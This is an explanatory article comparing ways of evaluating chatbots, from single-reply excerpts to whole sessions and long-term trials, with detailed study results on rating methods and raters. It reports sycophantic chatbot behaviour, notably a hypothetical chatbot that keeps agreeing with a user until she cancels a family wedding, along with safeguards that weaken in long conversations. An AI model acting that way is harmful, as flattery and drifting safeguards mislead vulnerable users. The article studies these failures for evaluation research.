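# Judging chatbots by short excerpts, whole conversations and long-term studies

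## What is being judged: a reply, a conversation or a period of use

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and write a reply by continuing the conversation so far. Developers, academics and regulators evaluate chatbots to find out whether their answers are right, whether people like them and whether they do harm. Most of these evaluations judge a single reply or a short exchange, but many people use one chatbot for months, and a judgment of one part may not hold for the whole. A reply that reads well may come from a conversation that went badly, and months of use may help someone a great deal even if a given conversation was unremarkable.

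Evaluators can choose from three broad designs. They can show a rater an excerpt, which is one or a few turns (a turn is one message by one speaker) without the rest of the conversation. They can collect a judgment of a whole session, which is one uninterrupted conversation between a user and a chatbot. Or they can run a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly over weeks or months.

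Marta, a hypothetical user, has moved to a new city and started talking to a chatbot in the evenings. One Tuesday she writes that her sister forgot her birthday. The chatbot answers that this must have hurt and that anger is a natural response. In an excerpt test, a rater compares that answer with another chatbot's answer to the same message and picks the better one. This is called a pairwise rating. The rater prefers the answer from Marta's chatbot because it is warm and to the point.

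The session that Tuesday runs to forty turns. By the thirtieth, Marta has decided not to go to her sister's wedding, and the chatbot, which has agreed with her at every step, is helping her word the refusal. It has never raised her sister's side. A rater who reads all forty turns gives the conversation a middling score, while Marta gives it full marks when she answers the same question as she closes the window.

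A longitudinal study would enrol Marta and several hundred other people and ask them every week how lonely they feel and how often they see friends. After two months, she may have reconciled with her sister, or she may be talking to hardly anyone except the chatbot. The Tuesday transcript is consistent with either outcome. Researchers could also learn little about the chatbot's effect from her scores alone, because people who move to a new city often find friends with or without a chatbot. The stronger studies are therefore randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign chatbots to participants at random so that they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the chatbot.

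### Two choices: how much to observe and what to ask

Marta's three evaluators differed in how much they saw and in what they asked. The table shows these differences separately because they are easy to confuse, and an evaluator who sees more is not necessarily examining something deeper.

| Span observed | Quality of the text | The user's liking | Later effects on the user's life |
|---|---|---|---|
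| Excerpt | Is this reply accurate? | Does the user prefer it to another reply? | Does someone who reads it act differently next day? |
| Whole session | Did the chatbot keep its facts straight for forty turns? | Would the user come back? | Is the user less lonely a week after this one talk? |
| Months of use | Does the chatbot agree more readily in March than in January? | Do people still enjoy it after two months? | Do they see friends more or less than a comparison group does? |

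The amount of material a study collects does not determine what it judges. A company may hold a year of somebody's chat logs and check only whether the replies were polite, while an experimenter may show people one reply and phone them a week later. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point when it separates static from interactive evaluation. It classes a study as static if it examines only single replies, however many human participants it has.

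Asking a different question can reverse the result even over the same span. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, collected 1,015 records of people working with four language models of the GPT-3 generation. In a crossword task, users rated one model, TextDavinci, well ahead of the others for helpfulness. But it significantly raised the share of correct letters in only one of the five puzzles, and on another puzzle the people who had it did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help. In a quiz task, users of TextDavinci both got the most answers right and found it the most helpful. Users' ratings are therefore some guide to a model's usefulness, at least over one sitting, but they don't measure it directly.

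### Four ways an excerpt can mislead

A rater who reads only a small sample can miss a rare fault. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious lapse, such as inventing a drug dose, in 1% of its replies, and that each reply is an independent draw. The chance that n replies contain no lapse is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^n. For twenty replies that is 18%, so a rater who reads twenty excerpts will probably pass the chatbot. For 300 replies, the number Marta receives in fifteen evenings at twenty an evening, it is 95%.

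Some of the situations that matter most are far rarer than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. A rater would need to draw about 30,000 messages at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the chatbot might well have answered that one properly. The same signs appear in about 0.07% of users active in a given week, so counting users instead of messages makes the figure seven times larger. OpenAI deals with the rarity by testing on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they are hard. Being able to choose the excerpts is a strength of short tests, but the failure rate on hard cases can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

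The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumption. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t, and its chance of a flawless run drops to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error. They then tested the assumption by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each and asking for a running total, turn after turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, they inserted different shares of wrong answers into the history, and the more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did not show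 this effect, so it may matter less for current systems than for those of early 2025. Lapses can still cluster because the same person returns to the same sore subject and the model is given the same history each time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable social behaviour in chatbots, offers some evidence of clustering in conversations. It extended 90 test conversations by three exchanges with a simulated user, a language model playing the human side, and found that a violation in the opening reply predicted later violations.

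When lapses cluster in a few conversations, scattered excerpts can be better than whole conversations for finding a rare fault. If the overall lapse rate is still 1%, but all the lapses fall in one conversation out of twenty, a fifth of the replies in those conversations are faulty. Reading 300 replies from 300 different conversations still gives a 95% chance of catching at least one lapse. Reading ten whole conversations of thirty replies each, which is the same number of replies, gives about a 40% chance, because ten conversations will often include none of the bad ones. With this pattern, most users notice nothing, while a few meet the fault repeatedly.

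An excerpt can also mislead when the problem is a pattern of replies that are each acceptable. Marta's chatbot kept sympathising with her in replies that no rater would mark down, and by turn thirty the wedding was off. Ibrahim and colleagues give another hypothetical case, in which a student talks to a companion chatbot every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but the student's decisions and attachments slowly shift. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites real cases from press reports, in which families describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal, rarely centred on a single catastrophic reply. These reports show that the pattern occurs but not how often, because the press doesn't cover users whose months with a chatbot were uneventful.

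Giving the rater or the chatbot more context solves part of this problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary unless they are read alongside earlier signs of distress. A polite, accurate answer to such a request looks good in a short excerpt but is a bad reply to someone who has shown those signs.

Some chatbot behaviour gets worse as a conversation lengthens. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. An excerpt from the start of that conversation would rightly earn a high mark, but the mark would apply only to that excerpt.

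Controlled experiments have found similar declines in problem-solving, where answers are easier to mark right or wrong. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction and gave the models the same information a piece at a time. Average performance across 15 models fell from 90% to 65%. The models tended to guess at a full solution too early and then stick with it. Since the drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, it has less to do with length than with receiving information in pieces, which is how most people give it.

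In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested the effect of length with 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to keep track of something such as warehouse stock, while the difficulty of the questions stayed constant. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within twenty turns. It stayed more than 0.5 higher when the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole history. The logical coherence of the replies fell much less than their accuracy, and their similarity across repeated attempts rose, so a rater who read one late reply without knowing the right answer would have had little basis for judging whether it was correct. The three models tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the size of the drop may not carry over to other models.

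Performance does not always decline as conversations get longer. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on yes-or-no questions in conversations of varying length and found that the effect depended on the model and on the wording around the question. Only one model, under deliberately misleading prompts, became both less accurate and less willing to admit ignorance. Two months after its admission about long conversations, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long, difficult conversations.

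A longer conversation can even improve a chatbot's answers, because it contains more evidence about the user. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month, in which a user moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Four models began to describe the user's state in clinical terms within the first week, another on day 14, and six more between days 21 and 26. The remaining four never did. In an excerpt from day 2, all fifteen would have scored the same on this criterion. The messages become more alarming as the conversation gets longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of length and content, and each model went through the script only once. The results do show how much a ranking can depend on which day's excerpt the evaluator uses.

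The last difficulty is that a person may change in ways that leave no trace in the conversation, so reading more of it doesn't help. Marta may stop calling her old friends and never mention it. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that finding manipulative language in a reply does not show that it swayed anyone's decision. An innocuous reply may also tip a decision that was already close. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), which classifies emotional harms by timescale, adds that people may be unaware of slow changes in their own views and expectations. If so, asking Marta how she is doing will not always be enough, and a study needs to measure what she does or compare her with people who used something else.

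### Who gives the verdict

Only Marta can rate the conversation knowing what she wanted from it and how it felt, though the crossword players show how far users can misjudge the help they get. A third-party rater, someone who took no part in the conversation, has to infer her experience from the text.

How reliably outside raters can judge a conversation depends on which quality they are asked about. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 124 crowd workers rate 200 written conversations about films on 18 qualities. They estimated reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the conversations rather than chance or the strictness of the rater. Averaging about five raters gave a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction, 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness.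 With a single rater, it was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for humanness. Many of the 18 scores also rose and fell together, a halo effect in which a rater's general impression influences each specific judgement. Both speakers in these conversations were human, so the figures apply to chatbots only by analogy, but the qualities that raters agreed on least are the ones that matter most for somebody like Marta.

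Even experts sometimes disagree about whether a reply is good. OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations were desirable.

An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score conversations in place of a human, is the cheapest of the four. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compared two such judges with human raters on 175 pairs of dialogues, where raters could choose either system or "about the same". The judges matched the human ratings 59% of the time on average, which is respectable, but the standard was low, since the humans matched one another only 47% of the time. Leaving out ties raised the figures to 76% and 65%, because the judges hardly ever called a tie, while people did so in 22% of ratings. Müller and colleagues recommend treating an LLM judge as one more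 rater, whose scores need averaging and checking like anyone else's.

### Why excerpts became the norm

Some of the reasons are historical. Laban and colleagues recall that earlier language models could not hold a conversation, so researchers tested them on single tasks. *All Required, In Order* (2026), a paper on medical dialogue, traces the habit to automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that a system's output shares with a reference text. These scores were convenient and let researchers compare systems, but they were only loosely related to whether a dialogue succeeded. Laban and colleagues found that even in most tests with several turns, each turn sets a subtask that a grader can mark separately.

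Other reasons for judging short excerpts still hold. A rater can judge an excerpt faster and more cheaply than a long conversation. A developer can give two versions of a model the same thousand prompts in one afternoon and know that any difference in the results comes from the versions. By the time a two-month study is reported, the company may have replaced the chatbot. Conversations with real users are the most natural, but no two users write the same thing, and experiments with them are hard to enlarge or repeat.

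Excerpts also fit the way developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson and colleagues note that such labels are cheap to collect and easy to optimise for. Each label applies to a particular reply, so it is clear what to reinforce. If Marta feels less lonely in November, it is much harder to tell which of the two thousand replies she has received since September helped. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore drifts towards replies that please users immediately, including sycophantic ones, which affirm a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it. This objection is serious for personal advice but much weaker for a request to fix a spreadsheet, where the user can see straight away whether the answer works. Anderson and colleagues limit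 their argument accordingly.

### Trials, field studies and simulations

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of evidence about months of chatbot use. Of these, only randomised trials can isolate the effect of a particular chatbot behaviour on people, for instance by giving one group a more flattering chatbot than another. Researchers can also pair the chat logs with established questionnaires at fixed intervals. But participants drop out, those who stay know they are being recorded, and the people willing to join may be unusual. The trials listed in the paper ran for three to twelve weeks, which is long for an experiment but short compared with how long a habit can last.

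Field studies examine everyday use through chat logs, diaries or conversations that users donate. They cover many more people and purposes, and users choose what to talk about and when. However, these studies cannot establish cause. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them so, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Companies also hold most of the data, and outsiders cannot easily check the companies' findings. The conversations are also likely to contain things that users never meant to share with a researcher.

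In simulations, a language model plays the user. This lets researchers run large numbers of conversations that would be dangerous to try on a real person. But most simulators cover only a few sessions, and the simulated lives become implausible over longer periods. Simulated people can also turn into stereotypes of the groups they represent, and a simulator is unlikely to produce a kind of harm absent from its training data. The most important limit is that a simulation can show what a chatbot would write to a person in a given state, but not how the writing would affect them. Sterna and colleagues' month-long script has the same limit, since no human user took part.

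Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why timing matters with the example of a user who gives ten signals of mental health trouble. They suggest that ten signals within one conversation may reflect curiosity or an exploratory discussion of the subject, while the same ten spread over ten weekly sessions may point to something more dangerous. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so an evaluator or chatbot that goes only by the amount of text cannot tell them apart. Their reading is open to dispute, since ten such remarks in a single evening could equally be an emergency, but the dates matter on either reading, and an excerpt does not include them.

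Chatbots face the same problem when each session starts afresh. OpenAI now has a separate model write short notes on earlier safety-related remarks, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. In its own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Those percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, but by making the change OpenAI acknowledges that a single session can be too short even for deciding what to reply.

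Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge interactions as well as outputs. They want tests that are built around what users are trying to do and that measure effects on users' beliefs, moods, decisions and reliance on the system. They would keep short tests, which work for toxic or illegal content because the harm is in the text and classifying it completes the evaluation. They also argue that once an experiment with people has linked a chatbot behaviour to an effect on users, a quick static test for that behaviour can serve as a surrogate measure, an early measurement used in place of an outcome that takes too long to observe.

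## Five rating methods applied to the same four chatbots

The rating method can change the result even when the chatbots stay the same. In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) described the two most common methods of the time, a pairwise rating of two possible next replies and a numerical score for a whole conversation. These methods differ both in how much the rater judges at once and in whether the rater chooses or scores, so if their results disagree, it is hard to tell which difference is the cause.

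*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compares choosing between chatbots with scoring them, each done both reply by reply and for whole conversations. Most of the researchers worked at Facebook AI Research, and they tested BlenderBot, the laboratory's own family of chatbots. Those models are long superseded, so their scores don't help anyone choose a chatbot in 2026. But the study is an early controlled comparison of rating methods, and it shows how much the methods can disagree about the same chatbots.

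### Methods, models and questions

The raters were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. In each conversation a worker played a character described in two sentences, the opening message was always "Hi!", and the exchange ended after six turns per speaker. A rater therefore had six chatbot replies to go on, against twenty in Marta's Tuesday session. The five methods were these:

- **Single-model per-turn.** The worker chats with one model and marks each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or as none of these.
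- **Single-model per-dialogue.** At the end of that same conversation, the worker scores the model from 1 to 5 on each question.
- **Pairwise per-turn.** After every message the worker sees two replies, one from each of two models, and picks one. The chosen reply enters the conversation, and both models continue from there.
- **Pairwise per-dialogue.** A third-party rater reads two finished conversations side by side, each between a person and a different model, and picks the better speaker. This is Acute-Eval, which Li, Weston and Roller introduced in 2019. They tried several wordings of each question and kept those on which raters agreed most. Because the conversations are already on file, a developer can compare a new model with an old one without collecting the old model's conversations again.
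- **Pairwise per-dialogue on self-chats.** The rater makes the same comparison, but in each conversation a model is talking to itself.

Smith and colleagues compared a reference model, BlenderBot3B, with three others that each differed from it in one characteristic. BlenderBot3B has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first of the other models was BlenderBot3B without the minimum reply length. The second was a smaller version with 90 million parameters. The third, Reddit3B, had learned from Reddit posts but lacked BlenderBot3B's fine-tuning, which is further training on purpose-made conversations.

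For each pair, raters said which model they would prefer in a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. The single-model methods don't compare models directly, so Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings at random for two models and counted how often BlenderBot3B scored higher.

### Where the methods disagreed

The table gives BlenderBot3B's win rate in each comparison, as a percentage.

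| Pair and question | Pairwise per-turn | Pairwise per-dialogue, human chats | Pairwise per-dialogue, self-chats | Single-model per-turn | Single-model per-dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: preference | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| Length: humanness | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
| Length: interestingness | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| Size: preference | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| Size: humanness | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
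| Size: interestingness | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| Fine-tuning: preference | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning: humanness | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
| Fine-tuning: interestingness | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

The methods differed most on humanness in the fine-tuning pair. Raters who chose between replies as they chatted favoured BlenderBot3B in 93% of conversations, while those who read two finished chats favoured it only 54% of the time. Smith and colleagues suggest that Reddit3B's replies often made little sense in context, and that this is more obvious to someone who has just written the message being answered than to someone reading two complete conversations.

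That explanation is plausible, but besides judging different amounts at once, the two groups of raters differed in that only the per-turn raters took part in the conversation. The single-model scores help a little to separate these two differences, because participants gave them for the whole conversation. By these scores, BlenderBot3B was ahead on humanness 73% of the time. Taking part therefore probably accounts for some of the gap, though a score and a choice are not strictly comparable either.

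The per-turn method did worst on the size pair, giving 49% on preference, against 60% for single-model per-dialogue scores. Smith and colleagues propose that a small difference in quality shows only over a whole conversation. Workers' choices between two similar replies may also have depended on which one touched on something they liked. In their written reasons for the fine-tuning pair, they often mentioned contradictions and whether the conversation flowed, but for the size pair many of their words were topics, such as hiking, the beach and dogs.

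The size result is also much less certain. The pairwise per-turn comparisons averaged 231 ratings each, from about 38 conversations. With that many conversations, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points either way, so the difference between 49% and 60% could easily be due to chance. Chance could not plausibly explain the much larger gap between 93% and 54%.

When raters compared the two models that differed in reply length side by side, they strongly favoured the one with longer replies, whether they judged single turns or whole dialogues. Raters who scored one model at a time hardly distinguished the two on preference or humanness. Smith and colleagues think the side-by-side view made the difference in length easy to notice.

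### From turns to a verdict on the conversation

The 93% is the share of conversations that BlenderBot3B won on humanness, not its share of replies. For the pairwise per-turn figures in the table, Smith and colleagues left out the first reply and counted each conversation as a win for the model that won most of the remaining five. When they counted replies instead, BlenderBot3B's share was 84%, or 81% with the first reply included. The counting rule accounts for nine points of the disagreement with the per-dialogue raters, but the disagreement is still large without them.

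The paper compares three rules for turning the same set of turn-by-turn ratings into a win rate. Suppose model A meets model B in three conversations of five rated turns each and wins 4–1, wins 3–2 and loses 2–3. Counting turns gives A 9 wins out of 15, or 60%. Counting conversations gives A 2 out of 3, or 67%. The squared rule falls in between. It gives a conversation with x wins and y losses the value x²/(x² + y²). A's values are 16/17, 9/13 and 4/13, which average about 65%.

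Counting wins by conversation instead of by turn enlarges almost any lead. If a model wins each turn independently with probability p, its chance of winning at least three turns out of five is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. For p = 0.84 that is 97%, so the rise from 84% to 93% is not evidence that the model is better over whole conversations than turn by turn. The effect also grows with the length of the conversation. A model that wins 60% of turns would win 68% of conversations with five rated turns and about 86% of those with 29. Two studies that count conversations can report very different win rates for the same pair of models just because one let people talk for longer.

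Counting conversations instead of turns also makes the win rate noisier. Smith and colleagues divided their ratings into 45-minute blocks of work. For the two chatbots that differed in size, the standard deviation of the win rate across blocks was 8 percentage points when they counted turns and 24 when they counted conversations.

Current models' scores also depend on the counting rule. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), which presents a toolkit for scoring multi-turn tests, compares several rules on an instruction-following test. GPT-5.4 scored 55% when each turn was scored by its worst result and each conversation by its worst turn, and 100% when the best result and best turn were used instead. GLM-5 scored 7% and 95% under the same two rules. The models' ranking stayed mostly stable, so the choice of rule matters more for a claim that a chatbot is 90% reliable than for a claim that it beats a rival.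 The appropriate rule depends on the use. For example, a single invented drug dose can outweigh thirty good replies, but an average over turns would almost hide it.

Averaging can also decide the ranking when some models are less consistent than others. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues applied four quantitative methods to single texts, the best and worst from each of four models, with only five raters per method. GPT-4 came first overall under every method, while the order of the others varied. GPT-4's texts tended to rank in the middle, but it won because neither was bad. An evaluator who compared only each model's best excerpt would have named a different winner.

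### First turns, last turns and the final score

Raters preferred BlenderBot3B's first reply to that of the smaller model, which has thirty times fewer parameters, only 26% of the time, probably because the smaller model more often began by saying hello. They preferred BlenderBot3B's second reply 56% of the time. An evaluator who showed raters only the opening exchange would have concluded that the smaller model was clearly better. Smith and colleagues dropped the first turn from their pairwise figures and the first two from their single-model figures, which raised BlenderBot3B's results in most comparisons.

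Because the single-model workers rated every reply and then the whole conversation, Smith and colleagues could fit a regression that predicts the final score from the six turn ratings. Later turns generally had larger coefficients, which the researchers read as a possible recency effect, the tendency to give more weight to what one has seen last. Later turns may also have predicted the final score better because they revealed more about the chatbot. Greetings reveal little, and some models changed as the conversation went on. On the preference question, for example, workers approved of 67% of Reddit3B's first replies but only 46% of its sixth.

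Studies of other kinds of conversation differ on whether early or late turns matter more. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than the turns before it did. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found a primacy effect, in which early turns matter more. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports both effects in people's ratings of their own happiness after talking to a chatbot.

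The order of good and bad stretches in a conversation may matter more than any fixed weight given to its beginning or end. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, analysed about 2,100 conversations that users had rated for satisfaction. Users rewarded an assistant that recovered from a poor start, and were especially frustrated when a promising start was followed by a breakdown. Averaging the turn ratings loses this information, because the average is the same in either order.

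Timing also complicates the final scores. Smith and colleagues collected every one immediately after the last reply, and they cite older psychological research in which the recency effect was stronger when people judged without delay. Marta, too, gave her full marks as she closed the window. The last few replies might have counted for less if someone had asked her the next morning.

### Drifting scores and hours of work

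Smith and colleagues found that single-model ratings depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because a different mix of workers was online. If one chatbot scores 4.2 on Monday and another scores 4.0 on Thursday, the difference may therefore come from the raters rather than the chatbots. To avoid this, the researchers collected single-model ratings for all four models at the same time. The day should affect pairwise methods less, since the same person sees both models, but the researchers still spread those comparisons over several weeks.

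For each model pair and question, pairwise per-turn rating took an average of 5.73 hours of work and pairwise per-dialogue rating took 6.03. The two single-model methods together took 4.39 hours per model for all three questions. Comparing two models on all three questions therefore took about 17 hours with pairwise per-turn rating, 18 with pairwise per-dialogue rating, and 9 with the two single-model methods combined. These totals measure the hours the researchers used, not the hours each method would need to reach equally firm conclusions. The fastest method for reaching a statistically significant result varied with the model pair.

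A newer paper, *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026), addresses the drifting scale directly, though for LLM judges. Each judge scores the same 32 conversations, which already have human scores. The method then shifts and stretches the judge's scores until their average and spread match the human ones. This makes scores from different judges comparable but doesn't change how each judge ranks conversations, so a judge that mistakes bad conversations for good ones will still do so.

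### Sensitivity is not accuracy

Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to win every comparison, and they treated a method as better the closer BlenderBot3B's win rate came to 100%. They therefore measured sensitivity to an expected winner. This is useful for a developer who needs to detect an improvement with few raters, but it cannot show which method is right. For example, a rater who always picked the longer reply would score very highly in the length pair.

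Most people talk to one chatbot at a time. When workers did so, they approved of 70% of BlenderBot3B's replies on the preference question and 71% of those from its twin, which gives shorter replies. They gave the two models final scores of 4.19 and 4.02. When workers compared the models side by side, about three in four of their choices went to BlenderBot3B. The comparison may have revealed a real advantage that isolated scores are too coarse to show, or it may have created a preference that would hardly affect anyone using the chatbot. The experiment has no outside measure, such as whether people came back, to show which is right.

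The two models in the size pair may be about equally good. Earlier Acute-Eval comparisons of their self-chats showed no significant difference, so a result of 49% could be correct. The researchers also chose the counting rule and which turns to leave out so as to separate the models as much as possible, which makes the per-turn methods look somewhat better than they are.

Even the whole dialogues were only twelve messages long, which leaves little room for a chatbot to repeat itself or forget what the user said, let alone for a pattern like the one in Marta's session to develop. A "per-dialogue" rating in this study is therefore a judgement of a few minutes' talk. Smith and colleagues say that three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule about when to use which method.

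### Comparisons with longer conversations and newer models

The advantage of pairwise choice did not carry over to longer conversations. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30 messages each, and had third-party raters judge them by several methods. With six possible pairs of chatbots and eight qualities, each method had 48 chances to find a statistically significant difference. Scoring every reply and averaging the scores found 26, scoring each conversation as a whole found 18, and choosing between two conversations side by side found 6. The methods were compared on equal numbers of conversations, but a side-by-side choice gives only one verdict on two conversations, while scoring every reply in them gives about thirty. Scoring every reply also took raters seven times as long per conversation as giving a single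 overall score.

Besides sensitivity, Finch and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the quality ratings given by the people who had held the conversations. Side-by-side choices did worst on both tests. The best predictor was a set of yes-or-no labels for specific behaviour in each reply, such as the chatbot contradicting itself or ignoring what the user had just written. The researchers still thought a single overall score might be the most cost-effective way to measure general quality.

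With a more recent model, choices and scores each provided information that the other did not. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a negotiation exercise with 23 rated turns. Each turn had one reply by a human scriptwriter and one by a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3. The 38 participants each covered about half the exercise. They picked the better reply at each turn and then scored both. Average scores did not differ significantly on five of six measures, including overall quality. Yet in 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half the participants chose the model's reply.

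The scores, however, showed that the model's overall quality fell relative to the human-written replies by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points on a five-point scale between the first turn and the last. The choices showed no significant trend, but support for the model's reply swung widely from one turn to the next, ranging from 5% to 68%, and such swings can easily hide a gradual change. Choices alone would have shown that people preferred the human writer, but not that the gap in quality was widening.

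Comparing conversations in pairs doesn't clearly make LLM judges more accurate either. Züfle and colleagues gave LLM judges 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, most about half an hour long, and compared the verdicts with the speakers' own ratings. When one conversation had gone very well and the other badly, the best text-based judge picked the better one 90% of the time by scoring each separately and 91% by comparing them. Choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, no judge reached 70% with either method. Two judges had done reasonably well with separate scores, but when comparing pairs they chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time.

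The same researchers also tested the judges on 200 phone-style conversations in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. Where human raters had a clear preference, they agreed with one another 84% of the time on which agent had handled the task better and 87% on which sounded more human. The best judges reached 65% and 67% on these two questions. Picking the shorter call did about as well as the best judges on the task question, whereas picking the longer conversation had worked for strangers' small talk. Researchers still collect human preferences on a large scale. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 21,352 participants compared 27 models through multi-turn conversations.

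A test of 17 recent models suggests that ratings of single replies may no longer distinguish well between good chatbots. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to ten rated turns with simulated users. An LLM judge scored every reply for qualities such as empathy and decided at the end whether the user had reached their goal. With one set of users, nearly all the models scored between 3.15 and 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, but the share of conversations in which the user reached their goal ranged from 53% to 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored within that empathy range, but their users reached the goal in 66% and 86% of conversations, respectively. A Gemini model played both the users and the judge, which may have helped Gemini 3 Flash.

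Here, too, the whole-conversation verdict measured something different from the per-turn scores, so the longer span alone does not explain the greater spread. The spread also depended on the users. With a second set of users, which Gong and colleagues built from demographic profiles instead of summaries of long chats, most models reached the goal at least 95% of the time, and the whole-conversation verdict barely separated them.

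## How much of the conversation the rater sees

A rater who judges a single reply may see the whole conversation or none of it. In Smith and colleagues' study, the per-turn raters were chatting with the bots themselves, so they already knew the context. Researchers who send replies to outside raters have to choose how much of the conversation to include, and each extra message adds to the rater's reading time.

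In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how the amount of earlier dialogue raters see affects their ratings. They took messages recommending films from 40 conversations and showed them to raters with none, some or all of the earlier dialogue. Each conversation had ten or eleven messages, and a person played the recommender. Three raters judged each message for relevance, meaning whether the film suited the user's request, and three judged its usefulness on a three-point scale. The usefulness raters also saw the user's next message, which often showed how the user had reacted to the suggestion.

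### Less context, kinder ratings

Raters who saw no earlier dialogue gave more favourable labels on both questions. Siro and colleagues think these raters had no grounds for marking a message down. If a user asks for another film like the first one, a rater who doesn't know what the first one was can only assume the suggestion fits. An excerpt test that hides earlier dialogue would probably overrate most chatbots, especially those that ignore earlier requests, because the rater can't see what they ignored.

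The effect on agreement between raters depended on the question. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If two raters each called half the messages relevant, a kappa of 0.53 would mean they gave the same label 77% of the time, and 0.70 would mean 85%.

| What the rater saw besides the message | Relevance | Usefulness |
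|---|---|---|
| No earlier dialogue | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some earlier dialogue | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All earlier dialogue | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request only | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement of the user's need by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Seeing more of the dialogue helped raters judge relevance, since these users tended to say early on what they wanted. But raters agreed less about usefulness when they saw the full conversation than when they saw no context. The user's next message was already direct feedback, and the earlier dialogue sometimes conflicted with it. For example, the recommender might repeat a film the user had already seen, and the user might answer that they would watch it. A rater who reads only that exchange counts the suggestion as a success, while one who has read the whole conversation has to decide which evidence to believe. The lower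 agreement may therefore reflect a real ambiguity that the shorter excerpt hid.

Raters with no context and raters with full context also gave different labels. Their relevance labels matched for 61% of messages, but their usefulness labels matched for only 15%, or about six messages in forty. Labels spread evenly at random over three options would match a third of the time, so the extra context seems to have moved many usefulness labels in the same direction. Raters within each group agreed reasonably well, so a researcher could not have told from their agreement that a different excerpt would change most of the usefulness labels.

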